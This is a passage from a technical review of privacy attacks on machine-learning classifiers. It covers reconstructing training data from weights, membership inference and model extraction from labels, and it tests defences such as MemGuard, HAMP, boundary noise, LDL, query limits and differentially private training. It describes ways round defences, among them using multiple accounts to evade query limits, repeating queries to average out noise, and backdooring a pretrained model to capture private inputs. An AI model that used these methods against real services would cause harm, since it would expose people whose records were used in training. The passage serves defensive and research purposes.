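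An attacker who knows that pixel values run from 0 to 1 can reject both copies. Refael and colleagues tested how much the search depends on such knowledge. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 500 random points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin, and started the search at various distances from the origin. All the searches fitted the equation about equally well, with final losses between 330 and 332. But the further the starting distance was from 1, the further the results were from the training points.

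They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment after adding a constant to every pixel of the training images, without telling the attacker. The results vaguely resembled a few training images when the constant was 0.5, and the search failed when it was 5. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several photographs, as expected from merging.

This is a harsh test for images, because an attacker normally knows which pixel values a service accepts. The averages are a more serious problem, since an average of two valid images is also a valid image.

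A better fit does not always mean a better reconstruction. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, ran the original method on a network trained on 500 images. As the fit steadily improved, the reconstructions got better at first and then worse. Replacing a stalled candidate in the search with two slightly different ones improved the reconstructions again.

Refael and colleagues conclude that networks trained for longer are harder to attack, because the closer the weights are to satisfying the equation, the further apart the split examples can be. But Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both can be right, because the theorem shows that distant alternatives exist but doesn't show that a search starting from realistic pixel values will end at one of them.

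### When the training examples are the only solution

Shen and colleagues asked when the equation has only one solution. They studied networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron raises its weighted sum to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU.

If the activation function's power is one, the network is linear and its weights depend on the training set only through the sum Σ λ_i y_i x_i. If the power is two, they depend only on Σ λ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ, a matrix that summarizes how the input features vary together. In both cases, many datasets give the same weights, however many neurons the network has.

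With a power of three or more, the weights almost always determine every margin example if the examples have length one, none is a combination of the others, and the network has enough neurons. For a power of three and d inputs, the proof needs at least d(d + 1)/2 hidden neurons, which is 307,720 for MNIST images. The networks that researchers have attacked had 1,000 per layer. The proof also doesn't cover ReLU networks. It therefore shows that unique recovery is possible in principle but doesn't explain why the experiments worked.

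### Whether weights help membership inference

Researchers disagree on whether having the weights makes membership inference more accurate than reading the victim's outputs.

In *White-box vs Black-box* (2019), Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that knowing the weights does not help an attacker tell whether a record was in the training set. Suppose training selects each possible set of weights θ with a probability proportional to exp(−total loss/T), where T measures the randomness of training. Adding a record z to the training set multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−loss of z/T), apart from a factor that does not depend on θ. The evidence that z was in the training set then depends on the weights only through the loss on z, which an attacker can calculate from a confidence score.

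Suri, Zhang and Evans disputed this in *Do Parameters Reveal More Than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024). They showed that stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches, does not select weights in this way. The best attack on a network trained with stochastic gradient descent also uses the gradient of the record's loss and the curvature of the total loss, which an attacker calculates from the weights.

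Golbari and colleagues built a membership attack on the margin equation. Reconstruction has to find both the examples and their multipliers, but this attack starts with candidate examples, so only the multipliers are unknown. It calculates the gradient of each candidate's output margin and looks for multipliers that make the weighted sum of these gradients point in the direction of θ. Candidates with large multipliers are likely to be members. The attack works on about 150,000 weights at a time and combines the results, because a non-member is unlikely to get a large multiplier every time.

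They compared it with the likelihood-ratio attack, which uses confidence scores and 256 shadow models, on image classifiers trained on 25,000 pictures. One of their datasets was CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with similar pictures from ImageNet. In the easier setting, the attacker knew the victim model's training settings, all the candidates came from the same source, and half were members. In the harder setting, the attacker did not know the training settings or the share of members, and 50,000 of the 80,000 candidates came from other datasets. The table gives the percentage of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

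| Dataset | ImpMIA, easier setting | Likelihood ratio, easier setting | ImpMIA, harder setting | Likelihood ratio, harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.48 | 5.28 | 2.76 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.66 | 24.26 | 14.86 | 7.90 |
| CINIC-10 | 3.67 | 7.59 | 5.32 | 2.27 |

An attacker who can imitate the victim's training does better with scores than with ImpMIA's use of the weights. ImpMIA did better only when the shadow models were poor imitations. Unknown training settings were not the main reason for its advantage, because the likelihood-ratio attack still led on CIFAR-10, by 2.56% to 1.48%, when only those settings were changed.

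Adding pictures from other datasets had a larger effect, but it also made non-members easier to recognize. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of a simple single-threshold attack rose from 0.59 in the easier setting to 0.76 in the harder one. Some of ImpMIA's success in the harder setting may therefore come from telling datasets apart, a problem that also affected some membership tests on extracted copies.

ImpMIA also works best when the candidates include most of the training set. When the candidates included only a tenth of it, the attack identified 3.01% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about the same as the likelihood-ratio attack's 2.98%.

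A reconstruction experiment also suggests that outputs can be nearly as informative as weights. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), Balle, Cherubin and Hayes studied an attacker who knows every training example except one. The attacker trains many shadow models, each on the known examples plus a different final one, then trains another network to predict the final example from a model's weights. When the researchers replaced the weights with the logits for 200 MNIST images or 500 CIFAR-10 images, the reconstructions were only marginally worse.

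In theory, if an attacker can calculate a network's weights from its outputs, the weights contain no more information about the training set than the outputs do, except for any information in weight differences that don't affect the outputs.

### Extracting first and reconstructing second

Haim and colleagues suggest in an appendix that an attacker could extract a model through queries and then reconstruct its training data. No one appears to have published an experiment that does both using only the labels the model returns. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face recognition model before inverting it, but that model was linear and returned confidence scores.

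The closest example for neural networks is *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), in which the attacker tampers with a pretrained model before the victim trains it further on private data. Some of the planted neurons each capture a training input in their weights. The attacker then queries the finished model along one input axis at a time to find the points where a planted neuron switches on. These points reveal the neuron's weights, and with them the captured input. The attack takes fewer than 10,000 queries because it needs the weights of only a few first-layer neurons, and the attacker has greatly amplified their effect on the output. It works only if the attacker can tamper with the model before the victim trains it, and it uses numerical outputs rather than labels.

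Without tampering, the attacker has to calculate the victim's weights, because a copy trained on the attacker's queries does not reveal the victim's training data. The margin equation applies to the copy's own training, so the copy's weights approach a weighted sum of gradients at those queries. Searching with those weights would, at best, recover images that the attacker had sent to the victim.

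### Rescaling extracted weights

*Normal Alignment* (2026), a study of how to recover the signs of neurons from labels, points out that even exact extraction does not determine the scale of each neuron. Ito and colleagues fix the scale by normalizing each hidden neuron's incoming weight vector to length one. This does not change the network's labels, but the rescaled weights usually no longer satisfy the margin equation.

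Let a be the list of weights leading into a neuron, including its bias, and u the list of weights leading out. Multiplying a by any positive number c and dividing u by c leaves the output unchanged for every input, so

a·∇_aΦ = u·∇_uΦ.

We multiply both sides by λ_i y_i and sum over the training examples. By the margin equation, the weighted sum of ∇_aΦ is a and the weighted sum of ∇_uΦ is u, so ‖a‖² = ‖u‖². At a solution, the squared weights leading into each neuron have the same sum as the squared weights leading out.

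For example, suppose a network has one neuron with incoming weights (0.3, 0.4), no bias and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The incoming weight vector and the outgoing weight both have length 0.5. The training example (2.4, 3.2), with a multiplier of 0.25, fits the equation, since 0.5 · 0.25 · (2.4, 3.2) = (0.3, 0.4) and 0.25 · (0.3 · 2.4 + 0.4 · 3.2) = 0.5. Extraction would return incoming weights of (0.6, 0.8) and an outgoing weight of 0.25. The extracted network gives the same output as the original for every input, but no training example fits its weights.

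The attacker can fix this without further queries. In the example, halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing one restores the original values. In a deeper network, rescaling one neuron unbalances its neighbours, so the attacker has to solve for all the scales together. The correct scales minimize the sum of all the squared weights. A standard optimization method can find them, because the problem has a single minimum when every neuron is connected to both the input and the output.

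The attacker also can't tell from labels alone whether the same weights were added to every class in the final layer. But each output margin is the difference between two logits, so its gradient adds to one class what it subtracts from another. At a solution, the final-layer weights therefore sum to zero across the classes, and the attacker can remove any shared weights by subtracting the average across classes.

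The attacker also doesn't know the overall scale of the logits. This doesn't matter for a homogeneous network, because the equation holds for any positive multiple of θ, with different multipliers if necessary. The networks that Ito and colleagues extracted have biases in every layer, so they are not homogeneous, and the attacker would have to search for the scale as one more unknown.

The rule about squared weights holds for gradient descent, with or without weight decay, but Adam and Muon would need different rules. Rescaling cannot restore neurons that the extraction missed, or separate neurons whose weights the extraction recovered only in combination. Small numerical errors matter less, since a real network's weights satisfy the margin equation only approximately anyway.

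### How far apart the two kinds of experiment are

The main obstacle to reconstruction is the size of the training set relative to the network. The margin equation gives one condition for each weight, and the unknowns are the training images' pixel values and one multiplier per image. Haim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that reconstruction should be possible only if there are more weights than unknowns.

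The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights and biases, and its 500 training images have about 1.5 million pixel values. The table gives the same counts for other networks. "Images allowed" is the number of weights and biases divided by the number of unknowns per image.

| Network | Weights and biases | Images allowed | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,074,000 | 1,325 | 500 |
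| Haim and colleagues, MNIST | 1,786,000 | 2,275 | 500 |
| Habani and colleagues, CIFAR-10, two layers of 100 | 317,400 | 103 | 500 |
| Ito and colleagues, MNIST, four layers of 16 | 13,546 | 17 | up to 60,000 |

The count agrees with what Habani and colleagues found when they varied the network's size. With gradient descent, the network with two layers of 100 neurons scored only 0.18 for its best 30 images. A larger network, with hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 100 neurons, has enough weights for 1,179 images and scored 0.42. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) also reports that reconstructions from 100 examples improve as the network gets wider.

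A network can have more weights than unknowns and still fit more than one training set. The network that Refael and colleagues trained on random points has 786,000 weights and biases and only about 392,000 unknowns, but many different datasets fit it. Some of its equations repeat information from others. Comparing these numbers can also be too strict a test, since the attacker only needs to solve for the margin examples.

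That exception is unlikely to help with the networks extracted from labels. If one of them was trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, there would be about 13,500 equations for 47 million unknown pixel values. With only 16 neurons in each layer, the network probably also misclassifies some of its training images, in which case the theorem about margin examples does not apply.

Extracting a network as large as those in the reconstruction experiments is equally far off. Ito and colleagues needed 5.3 billion label queries to extract about 13,500 weights and biases, and the CIFAR-10 network has 300 times as many. *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) reports exact recovery of networks with more than 1.5 million parameters, enough for about 1,900 MNIST images by the same count. Extracting networks of that size from labels alone would close much of the gap.

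Some networks that can be extracted from their logits are already large enough to determine training images. Jagielski and colleagues almost perfectly extracted a network with one hidden layer and 100,000 parameters. Counting one parameter per pixel, its weights could determine 127 MNIST images. But Refael and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, training sets very different from the real one can be equally consistent with the weights.

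A small test using only labels may also be possible. A network with four layers of 16 neurons, trained on ten MNIST images until it fits them closely, would give 13,546 equations for 7,850 unknowns. An attacker could extract it with roughly the effort that Ito and colleagues report, rescale the weights and run the search. The results might still be poor, since reconstruction has worked best on networks with 1,000 neurons in a layer. A network trained on so few images might also have many neurons that rarely switch on or off, which would make it harder to extract.

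## Defences and how they were tested

The owner of a model can defend it by changing its answers, restricting the queries it accepts or changing how it is trained. Only changes to training affect what the model retains about its training examples. The other two defences try to stop attackers from finding that information.

### Hiding or distorting confidence scores

The simplest defences are to return only labels or to round the scores. MemGuard, a more elaborate defence, alters the scores to mislead membership attacks but never changes the predicted label. An attacker who trains a copy on labels alone therefore ends up with the same copy with or without MemGuard.

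*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* tested MemGuard on the Texas hospital records. MemGuard cut the accuracy of a score-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, but the label-only attack stayed at 80.3%. The 50.0% also overstates the protection against attackers who receive scores, because they can always run the correct-label baseline, which reached 73.9% on the same model. MemGuard had looked effective because its developers tested it with attacks tuned on undefended models. If a score-based attack does much worse than the baseline, the defence has probably weakened only that attack.

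HAMP, a later defence, has the same weakness. It trains the model to be less confident, then replaces each input's scores with scores the model gave to random noise, arranged to keep the classes in the same order. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, reproduced a label-only attack on it. For each photograph, they queried 18 flipped or shifted versions and recorded which ones the model labelled correctly. A classifier trained on results from 64 shadow models turned this record into a membership score. The attack identified 28.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is close to a worst case, because the photographs were deliberately mislabelled and a model can usually reproduce wrong labels only by memorizing them.

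### Random labels near the boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, proposed a defence that works on labels. The owner chooses a width Δ. When a query arrives, the service moves it by Δ in both directions along each input axis and checks whether the model's label changes. If it does, the query is close to the boundary, and a two-class service returns the wrong label with probability

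1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε).

The owner also chooses ε, and smaller values mean more noise. The probability of flipping an answer near the boundary is 16% at ε = 1 and 46% at ε = 0.01, which is almost a coin toss. This satisfies boundary differential privacy, meaning that an attacker can learn very little from two answers near the boundary about whether the true labels match.

With Δ = 1/8 (on inputs scaled from −1 to 1) and ε = 0.01, the defence reduced the fidelity of copies by up to 12 percentage points for logistic regressions and small neural networks. For convolutional networks, fidelity fell by only 4 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker chose queries near the boundary, and by 1.5 when the attacker chose images at random. Ordinary users also receive some of the wrong labels. In all but one test, the service returned the model's own label for more than 80% of ordinary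 queries.

An attacker who can repeat a query can average out this kind of noise. The majority of nine independent answers is correct 99% of the time at ε = 1, while reaching the same accuracy at ε = 0.01 takes about 1,100 answers. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked the defence at ε = 1 by repeating queries. They reached more than 80% fidelity on all four of their datasets, close to the result without any defence.

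*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, concludes that this attack broke the defence, but Zheng and colleagues' design stores its first answer to each query and returns it whenever the query is repeated. Another survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), reports the failure only for a version that does not store answers. Storing answers does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can send many slightly different inputs instead. Each gets fresh noise, and nearly all have the same true label unless the boundary runs between them.

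*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that several major language-model providers alter their models' outputs to hinder copying, but that researchers have tested such defences only against narrow kinds of attacker. Studies typically assume that the attacker sends each prompt once, although repeating a prompt requires quite different resources from finding a useful new one.

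Zheng and colleagues did not test membership inference, and lowering a copy's fidelity does not necessarily protect training examples. On the Location data, a copy with fidelity 14 points below that of the best copy still leaked most of what the best copy did. However, its fidelity was lower because it was made with fewer queries, and noisy labels might hinder the attack more.

### Smoothing the boundary

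LDL, the defence from Rajabi and colleagues, moves the boundary instead of randomizing labels. For every query, the service adds random noise to the input several times, averages the model's outputs for the noisy versions and returns the class with the highest average. This is meant to make members and non-members need changes of similar size before their labels flip. Repeating a query doesn't undo LDL, because each answer is already based on an average and more answers only show the smoothed boundary more precisely.

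On images, LDL reduced the accuracy of a distance attack to about that of the correct-label baseline, or to 50% if the attacker did not know the true labels. LDL needs no retraining, but it runs the model several times for each answer and has no formal guarantee.

For records with yes-or-no features, LDL flips features at random instead of adding continuous noise. The table shows the strongest setting tested on each dataset. The baseline figures can be calculated from the two model accuracy columns.

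| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on non-members | Reported attack accuracy | Correct-label baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | None | 100% | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Location | LDL | 98.5% | 15.5% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| Purchase | None | 100% | 65.5% | 85.8% | 67.3% |
| Purchase | LDL | 59.0% | 13.5% | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Texas | None | 100% | 54.5% | 83.5% | 72.8% |
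| Texas | LDL | 36.0% | 17.0% | 62.0% | 59.5% |

On Location, LDL made the distance attack less accurate but the baseline far more accurate, because it made many of the labels for non-members wrong and changed few of those for members. With the baseline, an attacker sending one query per record would guess right 91.5% of the time, almost as often as with the distance attack on the undefended model. The baseline also improved on Purchase, where it became more accurate than the reported attack. LDL reduced the accuracy of both only on Texas, where the defended model labelled just 17% of new records correctly.

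### Query limits and detection

A provider can limit or monitor queries only while the attacker is building the copy, because the later membership tests run offline.

A strict query limit can make the copied model useless. On the Location data, 1,000 queries were too few to beat the correct-label baseline, but 10,000 were enough. If each account may send 1,000 queries, an attacker needs ten accounts to send 10,000. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* also predicts that attackers will get round limits by using multiple accounts, and reports that a direct attack beat the baseline by four points with fewer than 100 queries per example. No practical limit would stop the baseline, which takes one query per record.

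Other providers might look for suspicious patterns in queries. PRADA, a detection system, checks whether the distribution of a user's queries looks normal. According to *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021), it covers only attackers who create queries by altering or blending examples. It might therefore cover the attack by Oksuz and colleagues, which flips features in real records, but they did not test their attack against any detector. PRADA would miss an attacker who sends ordinary photographs, as Xiao and colleagues did. Zheng and colleagues add that users can collude, so a provider has to judge all users' queries together, which causes many false alarms.

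The alarm can also come too late. Yan and colleagues copied a logistic-regression spam filter whose owner wanted a warning at 60% fidelity. An existing monitor, which estimates the attacker's progress with a decision tree, gave the warning only at 90%, after about 1,700 queries. Their own monitor gave it at 70%, after about 800. They then used their monitor to increase the noise near the boundary as a user learned more, which kept copies between 50% and 60% fidelity. They acknowledge that this slows extraction but does not make it impossible.

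### Regularization and dropout

Defences applied during training are meant to keep the model from fitting individual examples too closely. L2 regularization, also called weight decay, penalizes large weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Differentially private training adds noise, and a smaller value of its parameter ε means a stronger privacy guarantee.

Oksuz and colleagues tested all three defences on the Location data. For each one, they trained a new victim, extracted a copy from its labels and ran the same membership attack on the victim and the copy. The table gives the strongest dropout and L2 settings they tried. Fidelity is the copy's agreement with the defended victim.

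| Defence | Victim's test accuracy | AUC on victim | Copy's fidelity | AUC on copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 0.892 | 91.3% | 0.896 |
| Dropout, 80% | 61.3% | 0.850 | 92.7% | 0.842 |
| L2, λ = 0.005 | 66.6% | 0.831 | 91.6% | 0.830 |
| Private training, ε = 100 | 61.2% | 0.849 | 86.1% | 0.792 |
| Private training, ε = 50 | 60.1% | 0.838 | 86.1% | 0.818 |
| Private training, ε = 20 | 60.0% | 0.764 | 85.4% | 0.735 |

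L2 regularization slightly reduced leakage and made the victim model more accurate, which is plausible because the researchers had deliberately overfitted it. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Every attack accuracy reported for these defences is a multiple of 1/300, so each test probably used 300 records, which would give a random error of about two percentage points. Chance may also explain why the copy leaked less at ε = 100 than at ε = 50, even though the privacy guarantee is weaker at ε = 100.

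*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) tested more defences on models that overfitted less. Its attacks used confidence scores and queried the victim model directly.

| Defence | Purchase, test accuracy | Purchase, AUC | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0.573 | 87.9% | 0.603 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 0.551 | 87.9% | 0.602 |
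| L2, strongest | 76.2% | 0.509 | 59.7% | 0.501 |
| L2 with more dropout | 84.5% | 0.514 | 84.9% | 0.536 |
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 0.594 | 86.5% | 0.673 |
| Private training, ε = 2.38 | 61.2% | 0.504 | 59.6% | 0.500 |

Label smoothing, which trains the model on slightly uncertain labels, made leakage worse on both datasets. Strong L2 regularization brought the AUC close to chance but greatly reduced accuracy. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) found the same trade-off, with test accuracy falling from 76% to 55% as the penalty increased. Regularization also doesn't guarantee protection for the person with the most unusual record.

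### Differentially private training

Differential privacy does make a promise about every record. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set E of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The probabilities come from randomness in training. When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability that training produces any particular kind of model.

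Most developers who train with differential privacy use DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes the loss gradient for every example in a random batch and shortens any gradient longer than a set length C to that length. It then averages the gradients and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. One example can therefore shift a step only slightly, and the noise hides shifts of that size.

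The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let D contain the target's record and D′ be the same set without it, and let E be all the models for which an attack would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate for that record, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

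The proof doesn't depend on how the attack works. The attacker may send any number of queries, train a copy on the answers and measure distances on it, but the attacker's final guess depends on the training set only through the victim model. Any random choices the attacker makes are independent of the record, so the inequality holds for each set of choices and therefore on average. The inequality holds even if the attacker has a perfect copy or the victim's true weights.

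The next table gives the highest true-positive rate that the bound allows at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, before adding δ. A typical δ of 0.00001 adds 0.001 percentage points.

| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2.38 | 10.8 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |
| 20 | 485 million | No useful limit |

At this false-positive rate, the bound passes 100% when ε reaches 6.9. At ε = 20, it would restrict only an attacker who misclassified fewer than about two in a billion non-members as members.

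The bound also covers each record separately. If a hospital trains on five scans of the same patient, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each scan weakens to roughly ε = 5 for the patient.

### Measured leakage and the guarantee

In the tests by Oksuz and colleagues, private training at ε = 20 reduced the AUC on the copy from 0.896 to 0.735 and the attack's accuracy from 88.3% to 72.0%. The noise hindered this attack, but the guarantee at ε = 20 does not rule out another attack that identifies nearly every member.

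The measurement can't show how much protection the noise gives. When half the test set are members, applying the definition of differential privacy in both directions limits an attack's accuracy to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. For ε = 1, the limit is 73%. An attack could therefore reach 72.0% accuracy under either a very strong guarantee or a nearly meaningless one.

Auditing tests how much a model actually leaks by planting an example that is easy to detect. Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a planted image and 200 without it, then calculated the smallest ε consistent with how well they could tell the two groups apart. For CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 10, this lower limit was 0.47 with a mislabelled photograph and 2.93 with an image designed for auditing. A better attack could raise both limits. Earlier audits, some with much more powerful attackers, came within 30% of the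 proven value, so an owner should not assume that the real ε is far below the proven one.

Modi and colleagues also tried to reduce what audits can detect. During training, their method repeatedly drops the records with the largest gradients, and they prove that this preserves the guarantee. It removed up to 10% of the training set and lowered the measured ε for the specially designed image from 2.93 to 0. A version without private training cut the success of the label-only attack used on HAMP to 0.95%. However, such a filter tends to remove mislabelled images, so these results provide little evidence about records that remain in the training set. A medical model trained without unusual patients might also serve similar patients badly.

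Privacy guarantees strong enough to be useful substantially reduce accuracy and can slow training. Modi and colleagues report that the best private classifiers for CIFAR-10 reached only about 60% accuracy at ε around 1 and needed ε around 8 to pass 80%, while ordinary training exceeds 99%. The loss of accuracy varies with the set-up. On Purchase, Modi and colleagues' model was 74.5% accurate at ε = 2, compared with 61.2% at ε = 2.38 for Khalil and colleagues' model. Khalil and colleagues' private training took almost three times as long as ordinary training.

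Differentially private training loses less accuracy when it starts from a model trained on public data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* found that this approach gave the best balance of accuracy and leakage among the defences it compared. Without public pretraining, matching the accuracy of undefended models required ε above 100.

### Protecting the model and protecting its data

Private training does not stop an attacker from copying the model. At ε = 20, the copy made by Oksuz and colleagues agreed with the defended victim on 85.4% of inputs and matched its 60.0% accuracy on new records. Yan and colleagues rejected one method of private training for logistic regression as a defence against extraction because it adds noise only during training. The finished model is still a logistic regression, so an attacker can solve for its weights from a few confidence scores. With a small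 enough ε, the attacker could have an exact copy and still learn almost nothing about any one person.

Noise near the boundary can hide a model's details but leave its training data exposed. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier with one input stores healthy patients at 0 and 8 and an ill patient at 4. It labels everything between 2 and 6 "ill". With Δ = 0.5, the defence randomizes labels within 0.5 of 2 and 6, so the attacker can't locate the boundary exactly. But a query at 4 is outside the noisy zones and always returns "ill". Without the ill patient's record, it would return "healthy". An attacker who knows the other two records can therefore tell with one query whether that patient's record is in the training data, whatever the value of ε.
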